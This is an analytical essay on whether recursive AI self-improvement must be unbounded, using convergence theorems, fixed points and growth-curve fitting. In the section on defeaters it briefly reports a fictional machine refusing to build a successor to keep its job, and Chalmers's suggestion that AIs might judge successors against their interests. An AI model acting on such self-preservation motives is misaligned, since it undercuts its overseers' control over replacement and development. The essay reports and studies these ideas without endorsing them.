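# Does "every AI can build a better one" mean improvement without limit?

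## The argument from one improvement to endless improvement

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, those design more capable ones in turn, and machine ability rises far above the human level. A related term, recursive self-improvement, covers any process in which AI improves the AI that will make the next improvement, whether or not this leads to an intelligence explosion. According to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Alan Turing described computers that might learn, improve their capabilities and soon outstrip people in 1951, and the statistician I. J. Good described the explosion itself in 1959.

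Even if every AI can build a better one, it does not follow that ability must rise without limit. People often picture the process as a chain with no last member, which makes the inference look safe.

### Good's argument

The standard statement of the argument is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and would leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He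 thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

If a machine designs better than people do, it can design something better than anything people can design, but it doesn't follow that it can design something better than itself. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) supplied the missing step in *The Singularity*. If people designed the machine, then it is one of the things people can design, so it can design something better than itself. Suppose the successor it builds is more intelligent and, for that reason, a better designer. The successor can then design something better than anything the first machine could design, including the successor itself, and the reasoning repeats with the next machine.

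This repair assumes that more intelligence always brings more skill at design, at every level the chain reaches. It also assumes that a machine that beats every engineer separately would beat all of them working together. That might not be true, and it matters because Good compared his machine with individual people, while a large organisation would presumably build it. If we grant the first assumption and replace the second with a requirement that the machine beat the whole organisation, we can conclude only that each system is better than the one before it, not how much better.

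### The chain in symbols

A *chain of successors* is a sequence of AI systems in which each system builds the next, more capable one. Its members are *generations*, numbered n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and x(n) is the capability of generation n. Representing capability as a single number is a large simplification, which Chalmers also makes at the start of his analysis.

The *improvement map* is the function F that takes the capability of one generation to the capability of the next:

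x(n+1) = F(x(n)).

The *gain* is x(n+1) − x(n). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the same set-up but writes the gain as a separate term, so that A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n)). Here A is capability and f(A) is what a system of capability A adds.

On an invented scale, the best human designers score 100 and build generation 0, which scores 110. Generation 0 builds generation 1, which scores 130, and generation 1 builds generation 2, which scores 160. So F(110) = 130 and F(130) = 160, and the two gains are 20 and 30. Each generation's capability is the starting value plus all the gains up to that point, so generation 2 scores 110 + 20 + 30 = 160.

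These gains are growing, but they don't determine F(160). Generation 2 might build a system at 200, one at 161, or nothing better than itself. In the last case, F(160) = 160, and 160 is a *fixed point* of the map. Hall (2007) describes such a case in *Self-improving AI*. If human intelligence is enough, given time, to create an artificial intellect equal to a human one, that AI could create another of the same level, and so could the next, but there is "no logical implication" that either the humans or the AI can improve themselves without bound.

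Chalmers's step excludes a fixed point along the chain. Assume that F is increasing, meaning that better builders build better systems, and that the first machine improves on itself, so that x(1) > x(0). Applying F to both sides gives F(x(1)) > F(x(0)), or x(2) > x(1). Applying it again gives x(3) > x(2), and so on. Even with its assumptions granted, the argument from design establishes only that every gain is positive for as long as the systems go on building.

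### Four claims

The phrase "every AI can build a better one" tends to slide between four statements:

1. For every system, a better system is possible.
2. Every system can build a system better than itself.
3. Every system does build a system better than itself.
4. The chain passes every level of capability.

Even claim 1, the mildest of these, is open to doubt. A fixed stock of hardware can run an enormous but finite number of distinct programs, so at least one of them has no superior. Claim 1 can therefore be literally true only if the hardware keeps growing. Otherwise it is an idealisation that may hold over a very long stretch.

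The possibility of a better system is no guarantee that the system below it can do the building. Systems more intelligent than a chimpanzee are certainly possible, since people exist. But chimpanzees, as Hall observes, will never create even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work on it. At their level claim 1 is true and claim 2 false. Hall gives the name "universality" to the hypothetical level at which a program can improve itself without limit, and treats it as an open question whether such a level exists and whether individual humans have reached it. (He ends up favouring the view that it exists, mainly because he sees no upper bound on what the scientific community as a whole can learn.)

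An AI that can build a better successor may not build one. Good knew of a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better machine because it did not want to lose its job. He thought this difficulty could be overcome, since the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. His answer addresses a machine's fear of replacement, but not a machine that has no inclination to change or people who stop the work. Chalmers calls such obstacles "defeaters", meaning anything that keeps a system from using a capacity it has: disasters, disinclination or active prevention. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely, and notes that very intelligent systems might see that creating successors is against their interests. He admits that the boundary with claim 2 is blurred, because a shortage of resources could count as either a bad circumstance or a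 lack of the capacity itself.

Suppose none of this happens, and every generation builds a better one for ever. Claim 4 still does not follow. The reason lies in the quantifiers, the words "every" and "there is", for which logicians write ∀ and ∃. With c(s) for the capability of a system s, claim 1 is:

For every system s there is a possible system t that is more capable than s.
∀s ∃t: c(t) > c(s)

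And claim 4 is:

For every level L there is a generation n whose capability exceeds L.
∀L ∃n: x(n) > L

Both have the pattern "for every ... there is ...", and I suspect that is why one passes for the other. <br>

Claims 1 and 4 apply "every" to different things. Claim 1 requires a better system for every system. Claim 4 requires that for every number, some generation has a capability above it, whether or not a system with exactly that capability has ever existed or could exist. If capability rises at every step in a chain, each generation exceeds the level of the one before. But all the generations may stay below some number, in which case claim 4 is false. The faulty inference replaces "every level that some generation has reached" with "every level on the scale".

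### No largest member and no upper bound

A quantity can keep increasing without ever passing a fixed limit. For example, there is no largest number below 1, because the number halfway between any such number and 1 is larger and still below 1. Starting from 0.9, repeating this step gives 0.95, then 0.975, and so on, never reaching 1.

An *upper bound* of a collection is a number that no member exceeds. For the numbers below 1, upper bounds include 1, 1.5 and 7. The least upper bound is 1, because any smaller number has members of the collection above it. A least upper bound need not belong to the collection, as here. The *ceiling* of a chain of successors is the least level that no generation exceeds, and the chain may approach it without ever reaching it. Claim 4 is that the chain is *unbounded*, meaning that it eventually exceeds every level on the chosen scale. A rising chain of numbers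 either is unbounded or has a ceiling.

Suppose that the capabilities of all possible systems, on some scale, are exactly the numbers below 1. Claim 1 is then true, because for every system a better one is possible, but claim 4 is false, because no generation can get past 1. So claim 4 doesn't follow from claim 1 without a further premise. Claims 2 and 3 don't supply that premise, because a chain of systems can keep improving forever while staying below 1, for instance if each generation covers half of the remaining distance.

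The argument lacks a premise about the size of the gains. Capability at generation n is the starting value plus all the gains up to that point, so claim 4 is true exactly when the running total of the gains eventually exceeds any given number. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this the "boundlessness condition" and treats it as a separate requirement. The condition depends on the whole infinite series, so measuring a finite number of generations can't settle it without an assumption about how the series continues. Chalmers's formal version of the argument adds a premise about proportional gains here.

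It would also not be enough to show that there is no upper bound on how good a system could be. A chain of AIs, each building a better one, could still level off if none of them could build the far better systems that were possible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes a case of this sort in its list of limits, in which the ascent stalls early because of limitations in the AI that began it.

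### What "infinite regress" means here

The *infinite-regress assumption* is that the chain of successors has no last member and passes every level of capability. As the example of the numbers below 1 showed, the first can be true without the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member and no last, in which each element leads to or generates the next. Its example of a harmless regress is the natural numbers, where every number has a successor. The natural numbers also pass every level, which may be part of why the two ideas are easily confused. In an endless chain of AIs, capability can stay below a fixed level even though the generation numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on grow past every bound.

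Philosophers more often encounter regresses as objections. If one thing is explained by a second, which needs the same explanation, and so on, the explanation is never complete. A chain of successors has a different structure. Generation 5 depends for its existence on generation 4, not generation 6, so ending the chain at generation 5 would not make generation 5 harder to explain. Which end of a regress to call the last is a matter of convention, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Infinite Regress Arguments*, but it is natural to count forward in time for machines that build machines. The usual objection to endless explanations therefore does not apply to an endless chain of machines. An objection to such a chain would need independent grounds for thinking that the number of generations is finite, such as limits on energy or time.

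### How much an explosion needs

Good concluded that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, which is a much weaker claim than claim 4. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, notes that many people have since questioned Good's "unquestionably", and describes a process that could continue "to the point of vastly exceeding human intelligence". Chalmers says that speed and intelligence go to infinity in the strict sense of "singularity", but he takes the core sense to be an explosion by Good's mechanism, with or without infinity. His argument leads to *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than the best humans, which he illustrates as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses "explosion" to mean extremely fast progress. *The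 Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* studies equations in which capability becomes infinite at a finite date, but its author is unsure whether anyone in the field believes this will happen.

Let S be the level at which superintelligence begins. An explosion requires some generation n with x(n) > S, reached reasonably fast. Claim 4 is stronger, because it requires the chain to pass every level, not just one fixed in advance. Put S at 1,000 on the invented scale, with the best human designers at 100. A chain with a ceiling of 5,000 passes S and can produce Good's explosion, even though claim 4 is false of it. If the ceiling is 200, the chain never comes near S, even though every generation improves on its parent. Proving that some ceiling exists would therefore not refute Good's conclusion. But claims 1 to 3 do not establish it either, because they are also true of the chain that stays below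 200.

Good starts with a machine that by definition far surpasses every human, so human intelligence is already far behind at generation 0, before any successor exists. Chalmers starts lower, with any AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, so his argument has to get the large rise from the chain of successors. Good did suggest how people might reach his starting point. If they could build a machine of ordinary human attainments, he thought it "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would make it ultraintelligent. The argument from design does not support this estimate of the size of a gain.

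## How capability can rise at every step and still have a ceiling

If each generation covers half of the remaining distance to the level 1, the improvement map is F(x) = (x + 1)/2. From x(0) = 0 the chain runs

0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375, ...

The distance to 1 starts at 1 and halves with each generation, so after n generations it is 2^(−n), and

x(n) = 1 − 2^(−n).

The chain passes 0.99 at generation 7 and 0.999 at generation 10. It eventually passes every level below 1 but never reaches 1. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) accordingly treats "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" as different claims.

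### Rising chains with an upper bound

Nobody has a formula for the improvement map of real AI systems, but the monotone convergence theorem doesn't require one. By the theorem, any sequence that never falls and has an upper bound has a limit, meaning a level that the sequence eventually stays as close to as you like. This limit is the sequence's least upper bound.

To prove this, let C be the least upper bound. The level C − 0.01 is below C, so it is not an upper bound, and some generation must exceed it. Every later generation is at least as capable as that one, because capability never falls along the chain, and none exceeds C. So that generation and all later ones are within 0.01 of C. The same reasoning works for any smaller margin.

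An endless rising chain that has a ceiling therefore converges to it. The theorem doesn't give the height of the ceiling or the number of generations needed to get near it. But it does imply that the gains must shrink towards zero, because once two successive generations are both within 0.01 of C, the gain between them is at most 0.01. Chalmers expects the laws of physics to prevent intelligence from growing without limit. If he is right, the gains in any endless chain must eventually dwindle, however large they are at first.

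### Adding up the gains

A chain of AIs with dwindling gains does not necessarily have a ceiling. That depends on the total of the gains, which can be finite or infinite even when the gains shrink to zero.

Consider three chains that start from 0. The gain that produces generation n is 1/2^n in one of them, 1/n² in another and 1/n in the last. Their capabilities are:

| Generation | Gains of 1/2^n | Gains of 1/n² | Gains of 1/n |
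|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 1.550 | 2.929 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.635 | 5.187 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.644 | 7.485 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.000 | 1.645 | 14.393 |
| Ceiling | 1 | about 1.645 | none |

With gains of 1/n², a comparison shows that there is a ceiling. For n of 2 or more, 1/n² is less than 1/(n − 1) − 1/n. When you add up these differences, each −1/n cancels the +1/n in the next, and the total stays below 1. Adding the initial gain of 1 keeps the chain below 2. (The exact ceiling is π²/6.)

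If the nth gain is 1/n, the total has no ceiling, as Nicole Oresme proved around 1350 by grouping the terms. The gains 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, because 1/3 is more than 1/4. The next four gains, from 1/5 to 1/8, also add up to more than 1/2, and so do the next eight and the next sixteen. There is always another group that adds more than 1/2, so the total eventually passes any level.

This chain has no ceiling, but it rises very slowly. It needs 12,367 generations to pass a capability of 10, and about 1.5 × 10^43 to pass 100. Capability can therefore grow without limit and still grow far too slowly to matter.

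A small difference in how fast the gains shrink can also determine whether capability has a ceiling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that even gains of 1/(n log n), which shrink faster than 1/n, sum to infinity. Gains of 1/n^1.01 sum to about 100.6, although at generation 1,000 they are only about 7% smaller than gains of 1/n.

### Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5%

Chalmers gives an example of this kind when he considers how his own argument might fail. The argument relies on what he calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He suggests that returns might diminish beyond a certain point, so that a 10% increase in intelligence leads to only a 5% increase at the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. He considers this perhaps the most serious "structural" obstacle to an intelligence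 explosion, meaning one that lies in the relation between intelligence and design ability rather than in motives or circumstances.

Percentage gains compound, so the factors have to be multiplied:

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × ...

The running product is 1.1, then 1.155, 1.184, 1.199 and 1.206, and it tends to about 1.214. It stays finite because 1 + p is never more than e^p, so the whole product is at most e^(0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + ...) = e^0.2, or about 1.221. However many generations follow, capability never rises more than about 21.4% above its starting point, and nearly half of that rise comes in the first step.

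If such a chain starts at 100, the level of the best human designers on the invented scale, it never reaches 122. Chalmers mentions 100 times human intelligence as a possible threshold for superintelligence, which would be 10,000 on that scale.

But a small change to the example removes the ceiling. Suppose the gain at step n is 10%/n, giving gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, 2% and so on. The first two match Chalmers's example. Each gain p multiplies capability by 1 + p, and the product of these factors is always at least 1 plus the sum of the gains. That sum is infinite, as it is for the fractions 1/n, so capability grows without limit, though it takes 622 generations to double and roughly 6 × 10^19 to rise a hundredfold. Both chains have diminishing returns, so whether growth is limited depends on how fast the returns diminish.

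### Fixed points and cobweb diagrams

You can use a cobweb diagram to see where a chain is heading without doing any calculations. The horizontal axis shows the builder's capability, and the vertical axis shows its successor's. The diagram includes the curve y = F(x) and the diagonal y = x, on which a successor would be exactly as capable as its builder.

A vertical line from x(0) on the horizontal axis meets the curve at height x(1). A horizontal line from there meets the diagonal at horizontal position x(1), and a vertical line from that point meets the curve again at height x(2). Repeating these steps draws a staircase between the diagonal and the curve. Each rise from the diagonal to the curve is a gain. The gain is zero where the curve meets the diagonal, which is called a fixed point.

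For F(x) = (x + 1)/2, the curve is a straight line that starts at height 0.5, has slope 1/2 and meets the diagonal at 1. The staircase climbs between the two lines toward the point where they meet, and each step is half the size of the one before.

If F is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps, the ceiling C of a chain must be a fixed point. Late generations are all close to C, so their successors are close to F(C). But those successors are also late generations, so they are close to C. Both can hold only if F(C) = C.

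If better builders build better systems, a chain that starts below a fixed point can't get past it. When x is below a fixed point C, F(x) is below F(C), which equals C. So the whole chain stays below the lowest fixed point above its start. The curve may rise above the diagonal again beyond that point, and systems there might be able to improve enormously, but this chain will not produce them.

Chalmers discusses a similar worry, that gradual improvement starting from the human cognitive system might get stuck at a local maximum, a design that no small change improves. He thinks this unlikely to happen early, because there are so many ways to vary a design, and because a designer can spot a promising region some distance away and leap to it. In the diagram, F already includes such leaps, because it gives the successor's capability whatever method the builder uses. The ability to leap may mean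 that a particular level is not a fixed point, but if a level is a fixed point even with leaps included, the chain cannot get past it.

The slope of the curve at the fixed point determines how quickly the chain approaches C. Suppose the slope is m, between 0 and 1. If a builder near the fixed point falls short of C by a small amount d, its successor falls short by about m × d, and the AI n generations after the builder by about m^n × d. Mathematicians call this geometric convergence. Four generations reduce the shortfall to about a sixteenth if m = 1/2, while reducing it to about a tenth takes 22 generations if m = 0.9.

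If the slope is exactly 1, the approach is much slower. The map F(x) = x + (1 − x)²/2 has its fixed point at 1, where the curve touches the diagonal. Starting from 0, the chain goes to 0.5, 0.625 and 0.695, and after 100 generations it is still nearly 2% short of the ceiling. Its gains eventually shrink roughly like 2/n², so their sum is finite but converges slowly.

### A chain that begins by doubling

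In all the examples so far with a ceiling, the gains shrink from the start, which at least gives some warning. Gains can also grow for many generations before they shrink. The Beverton–Holt map, which Ray Beverton and Sidney Holt introduced in 1957 to model fish populations, behaves like this. With a growth factor of 2 and a ceiling of 100, it is

F(x) = 2x/(1 + x/100).

When x is small, the denominator is close to 1 and each generation is nearly twice as capable as its builder. At x = 100 the denominator is 2, which cancels the doubling, so 100 is a fixed point.

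Taking reciprocals gives an exact formula. Since 1/F(x) = 1/(2x) + 1/200, the quantity 1/x − 1/100 halves with every generation. From x(0) = 1 it starts at 0.99, which leads to

x(n) = 100/(1 + 99 × 2^(−n)).

| Generation | Capability | Plain doubling | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 1.98 | 2 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 4 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 7.48 | 8 | 3.59 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 16 | 6.44 |
| 5 | 24.4 | 32 | 10.5 |
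| 6 | 39.3 | 64 | 14.8 |
| 7 | 56.4 | 128 | 17.1 |
| 8 | 72.1 | 256 | 15.7 |
| 9 | 83.8 | 512 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 91.2 | 1,024 | 7.4 |

The gains keep growing until generation 7, when the chain is already past half its ceiling. Someone who had seen only generations 0 to 4 could fit each of them to within 4% by assuming that capability grows by a factor of 1.93 per generation. That assumption predicts about 720 for generation 10, nearly eight times the true value.

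The ceiling affects the early generations only slightly. While the chain is well below its ceiling, it falls short of plain doubling by a fraction of roughly x(n) divided by the ceiling, so at 1% of the ceiling the shortfall is about 1%. If the ceiling were 10,000 instead of 100, generation 5 would be at 31.9, compared with 32 under plain doubling.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the same point in continuous time. It takes an equation for exponential growth and subtracts a term that is tiny at first but dominates later. The result is an S-shaped (logistic or sigmoid) curve that is nearly exponential early on. According to the paper, growth faster than exponential could end the same way.

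*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies a related idea to AI research. In its model, research has a frontier X, and the difficulty of further progress at capability x grows like β/(X − x), where β is a positive constant. If X = 100 and β = 1, the difficulty is 0.02 at capability 50, 0.1 at 90 and 1 at 99. Self-amplification depends on the boost that AI gives to further research, divided by this difficulty. If the boost stays bounded, this ratio falls toward zero as capability approaches X, so AI progress could feed on itself for a while and then stop doing so. X may not be a final ceiling, because it belongs to one research paradigm and a major scientific advance could move it.

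### Estimating a ceiling from early generations

With perfect measurements and the right type of equation, three early values would be enough to find the ceiling. The reciprocals of the Beverton–Holt values follow a linear rule, so 1, 1.98 and 3.88, taken to enough decimal places, give a ceiling of exactly 100. But if the measurement of generation 2 (3.88) is 1% too low, the calculated ceiling is 49, and if it is 1% too high, the calculation gives no ceiling.

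*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports the same kind of sensitivity for logistic growth. When the data came only from the early and middle periods, the range of plausible ceilings was extremely wide.

In *Predictability* (2020), Castro, Ares and colleagues fitted a model to the daily number of active COVID-19 cases in Spain up to 29 March 2020, while the number was still rising. The model matched the past data well, but its forecasts ranged from a curve that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially. The estimated chance that the existing lockdown would bring the epidemic under control was only 26%. Cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so the peak doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

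Better data would not have removed the problem. Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with error-free data generated from the model itself, and the forecasts still spread widely. They also warn that a bend in the curve does not prove that growth is about to end, because it can mark the change to a slower exponential. An epidemic would end for different reasons than a chain of AI systems, but in both cases a turning point is hard to forecast from the growth phase.

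A run of exponential growth is weak evidence against a ceiling, but forecasters can also err by predicting a ceiling that is too low. The review *Forecasting* (2020) warns that programs for fitting S-curves tend to make the curve flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and it advises forecasters to favour the fit with the highest ceiling. A fitted curve that flattens soon is therefore weak evidence for a low ceiling.

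Both problems affect the best-known data on AI progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes with 50% probability. GPT-4's time horizon is 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani instead fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). Their curve passed its inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, on 6 June 2025.

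The sigmoid fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. This comparison unfairly favours the sigmoid, because Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise this error, while METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable, and that data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau.

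They also propose that several technologies, each with its own ceiling, could together produce what looks like exponential growth. Suppose overall capability is the product of several technologies, such as the underlying language model and its training in step-by-step reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. As long as a new technology starts improving rapidly when the previous one flattens, the product keeps growing rapidly. It levels off only when no new technology arrives, and the earlier data would not show when that will happen.

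The newest model in their data dates from November 2025, so the fit cannot show how progress went in 2026, but later models can test it. A sigmoid of this kind reaches half its final height at its inflection point, which the fit places in June 2025. The fit therefore implies that the time horizon will never exceed twice the curve's value for that month. A single model clearly above that level would refute this ceiling but would not rule out a higher one.

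## When improvability at every level does force unlimited growth

With F(x) = (x + 1)/2, every system below 1 can build a better one, but a system at exactly 1 could build only its equal. No generation in the chain ever reaches 1. Now suppose that F is continuous and that a system at any level on the scale could build a better one, whether or not any generation reaches that level. Then the chain cannot have a ceiling.

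### The continuity theorem

Suppose F is defined and continuous at every level from x(0) upward, and F(x) > x at each of these levels. Then the chain is unbounded.

To prove this, suppose the chain had a ceiling L. Since L is above x(0), F is defined there. When F is continuous, a chain's ceiling is always a fixed point, because later generations and their successors approach the same level. So F(L) = L, which contradicts F(L) > L.

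The proof doesn't require F to be increasing. A stronger builder might produce a worse successor than a weaker builder would, as long as each successor is better than its own builder.

"Every system can build a system better than itself" therefore implies unlimited growth if three conditions hold. The systems must keep building. "Every system" must cover a system at each level of the scale, including levels that nobody has reached. And tiny differences between builders must lead to only tiny differences between their successors.

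*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* has a similar requirement for continuous time, called the "positivity condition". The growth rate f(A) must be above zero at every capability level A from the starting level A₀ upward. The time needed to climb from A₀ to a higher level is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ to that level. If f is continuous and positive, this integral is finite for every higher level, so capability reaches each one in finite time.

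### A minimum gain on every bounded range

Continuity matters here only because it stops the gains from shrinking toward zero partway up the scale. A more general condition ensures this even if F jumps. For every level B above x(0), there must be a positive number m such that F(x) − x is at least m for every x between x(0) and B. Each generation in that range then leads to one at least m higher, so the chain leaves the range after at most about (B − x(0))/m generations. Since this holds for every B, the chain is unbounded.

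A continuous F that improves every level always meets the condition, because its gains also vary continuously and so have a minimum on any closed, bounded range, which is positive because every gain is positive. This minimum may shrink as the range grows, so the condition is weaker than the fixed minimum step in Chalmers's argument. With gains of 1/x, for example, m is 1/10 on the range from 1 to 10 and 1/100 on the range from 1 to 100.

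If better builders always build better systems, the condition is also necessary. Suppose every level is improvable, but the gains on some bounded range get as close to zero as you like near some level c. This must happen just below c, because builders just above c do at least as well as a builder at c, whose successor is a definite distance above c. Builders just below c barely improve on themselves, and weaker builders build nothing better, so a chain that starts below c never gets past it.

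So if every system can be improved, a chain can level off only when no system can have the limiting capability, when F jumps at the limit, or when the rule changes along the way.

### A limit that no system can occupy

If the possible capabilities are exactly the numbers below 1, then F(x) = (x + 1)/2 is continuous and improves every possible system, yet the chain converges to 1. The theorem doesn't apply because F is not defined at 1.

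Algorithms for multiplying matrices (square tables of numbers) behave like this. The school method for two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to log₂7, about 2.81. The greatest lower bound of the exponents that algorithms can achieve is called ω. In *On the Asymptotic Complexity of Matrix Multiplication* (1982), Coppersmith and Winograd proved results of the form "given one algorithm, there exists a better one", and concluded that no single algorithm achieves ω.

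If an algorithm's score is 3 minus its exponent, the school method gets 0 and Strassen's gets 0.19. Every algorithm can be beaten by one with a higher score, but the scores have a ceiling at 3 − ω, which none of them reaches. For decades nobody knew the value of ω. Many computer scientists expected it to be 2, which would put the ceiling at 1 and, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, make multiplying matrices almost as fast as writing down their entries. In November 2026 OpenAI released a partly machine-checked proof that ω is exactly 9/4. On that result the ceiling is 0.75. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues had often been extremely confident that ω was 2. They knew that every algorithm could be improved, but they could not work out the ceiling from that.

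Reliability in real AI could have an unattainable limit of this kind. One system might get 99% of its tasks right, its successor 99.5%, and the next 99.75%, with no system ever reaching 100%. Improvement would then level off as systems approached perfection at those tasks. But an unattainable limit can also fall well short of what experts had hoped for, as it does for matrix multiplication if ω is 9/4.

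### Jumps, and why the starting point can matter

Now let every level be attainable, and define F in two pieces:

F(x) = (x + 1)/2 if x is below 1,
F(x) = x + 1 if x is 1 or more.

Every level is improvable, but whether a chain grows without limit depends on where it starts. A chain that starts at 1 runs 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on without limit. A chain that starts at 0 runs 0, 0.5, 0.75 and never reaches 1, and neither does one that starts at 0.999. This is because F jumps at 1, so a builder just below 1 produces a successor that is also just below 1, while a builder at 1 produces a successor at 2.

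A small push from outside could make the growth unlimited. In the chain that starts at 0, generation 10 stands at about 0.99902. If human engineers added 0.001, the system would be just above 1, and each later generation would gain a full unit.

Most jumps in F don't stop the chain. For example, if F(x) is x + 1 below 10 and x + 5 from 10 upward, each step below 10 gains 1, so the chain passes 10. A jump keeps the chain below it only if the gains shrink to zero just below the jump.

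For real AI, a trap of this kind would be a threshold that systems get ever closer to by refining their own designs but never cross, even though they could improve further beyond it. Hall's hypothetical level of "universality", from which a program could improve itself without limit, might be such a threshold, and so might the boundary between two technologies. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that even an optimal silicon chip may be far below the physical limits of computing, and that even an optimal neural network may be far below the best intelligence possible with the same amount of computation. An AI that only refined silicon chips would stall near the best of them, while one that began with a different kind of hardware might go on. The paper leaves open whether all intelligence explosions must end at the same level, but in the two-piece map they can end at different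 levels.

A perfectly sharp jump is an idealisation. In practice, the question may be whether a narrow gap remains between the curve and the diagonal. The map F(x) = x + (1 − x)²/2 has a fixed point at 1, and a chain starting at 0 never passes it. Adding just 0.000001 to every gain removes the fixed point, so by the continuity theorem the chain is unbounded. But it takes about 2,200 generations to pass 1 and about 2,200 more to reach 2. No realistic measurement near level 1 would distinguish a gain of one millionth from no gain, so nobody could tell at that point whether the chain had stopped for good or would grow without limit.

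### Rules that change as resources run down

The theorem also assumes that the same F applies to every generation. Suppose instead that generation n adds 1/2^(n+1) to its own capability, whatever its level. Each generation's rule is continuous and would improve a system at any level, but the gains add up to only 1.

Capability itself need not cause the slowdown. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, describe an improvement operator R that takes resources as inputs as well:

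I(n+1) = R(I(n); C(n), D(n), E(n), K(n)).

Here I is capability, and C, D, E and K are compute, data, energy and capital. Another function updates the resources after each cycle, based on current capability and resources. An AI can therefore earn or build more resources, but it can also use them up.

Suppose each generation uses up half of the remaining compute and gains that much capability. Starting from capability 0 and a compute stock of 1, the gains are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, the same chain as covering half of the remaining distance to 1 each time. A system at any level could improve as long as some compute was left, but the chain levels off because the stock runs down.

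As in the continuity theorem, if R is continuous and capability and resources both converge, then R produces no gain at their limits. In the example, those limits are a capability of 1 and no compute. Ruling out a ceiling this way therefore requires assuming that AI could still improve with its resources exhausted. A more plausible assumption is that resources stay between fixed positive bounds, and that AI at any capability can improve with any level of resources within those bounds, endpoints included. Then the gains have a positive minimum on every bounded range of capability, so the chain is unbounded.

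Jafari and colleagues assume that each gain is at least a × φ(I), where I is capability, a depends only on resources, and φ(I) never falls as capability rises. The total gain is therefore at least φ(I(0)) times the sum of the a's, where I(0) is the starting capability. If φ(I(0)) is positive and the sum is infinite, capability grows without limit. If resources dwindle so fast that the sum is finite, the assumption guarantees only a limited rise, though the actual rise could be greater.

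Jafari and colleagues' main theorems instead concern whether capability can become infinite at a finite date, which they call a singularity. They prove that it can't if the growth rate is at most a bounded multiple of capability. But if the growth rate is exactly proportional to capability, growth is exponential and has no ceiling. A test that rules out a singularity is therefore no evidence that AI progress will level off.

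The same goes for many of the physical limits in their framework. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on the temperature, so a cap on a data centre's power also caps how fast it can process information irreversibly. Memory and communication bandwidth set further caps. These all limit speed, so a data centre with constant power could in principle contribute to improvements for as long as it ran.

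A finite total of resources can cap growth. Jafari and colleagues bound the growth rate by Φ(I) × φ(t), where Φ depends on capability I, and φ(t) is the rate at which power and bandwidth can support learning at time t. If Φ(I) = I and φ adds up to 5 over all future time, capability can never rise by more than a factor of e^5, or about 148. Whether resources cap real AI depends partly on whether the limiting resource is a steady flow or a finite stock. Sunlight could provide a steady flow of electricity for billions of years. The existing stock of human writing is finite, although AI could add synthetic data, to which the framework gives less weight.

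The framework's capability scale causes a separate difficulty. Jafari and colleagues calculate capability from a model's losses (error scores) on a set of benchmarks. Capability rises by 1 when the average ratio of these losses to an "irreducible" minimum falls by a factor of e. If the minimum really is irreducible, the ratio cannot go below 1, so capability has a ceiling and can never become infinite, whatever the resources. For example, a model whose loss is twice the minimum on every benchmark can rise by at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

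If the rule stays the same, some system could have the limiting capability, and F is continuous there, then capability can level off only if that system can't be improved. In the Beverton–Holt map, this system has capability 100. It would be an exception to "every AI can build a better one", but the chain approaches 100 without reaching it, so every AI actually built would still have a better successor. A record of successful improvements, however long, therefore can't rule out an exception higher up.

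### Unlimited growth can be slow

The theorem gives no useful minimum speed. Let F(x) = x + 1/x and start at 1, so that the chain runs 1, 2, 2.5, 2.9 and so on. F is continuous and always adds something, so there is no ceiling. Squaring both sides shows how fast the chain climbs:

x(n+1)² = x(n)² + 2 + 1/x(n)².

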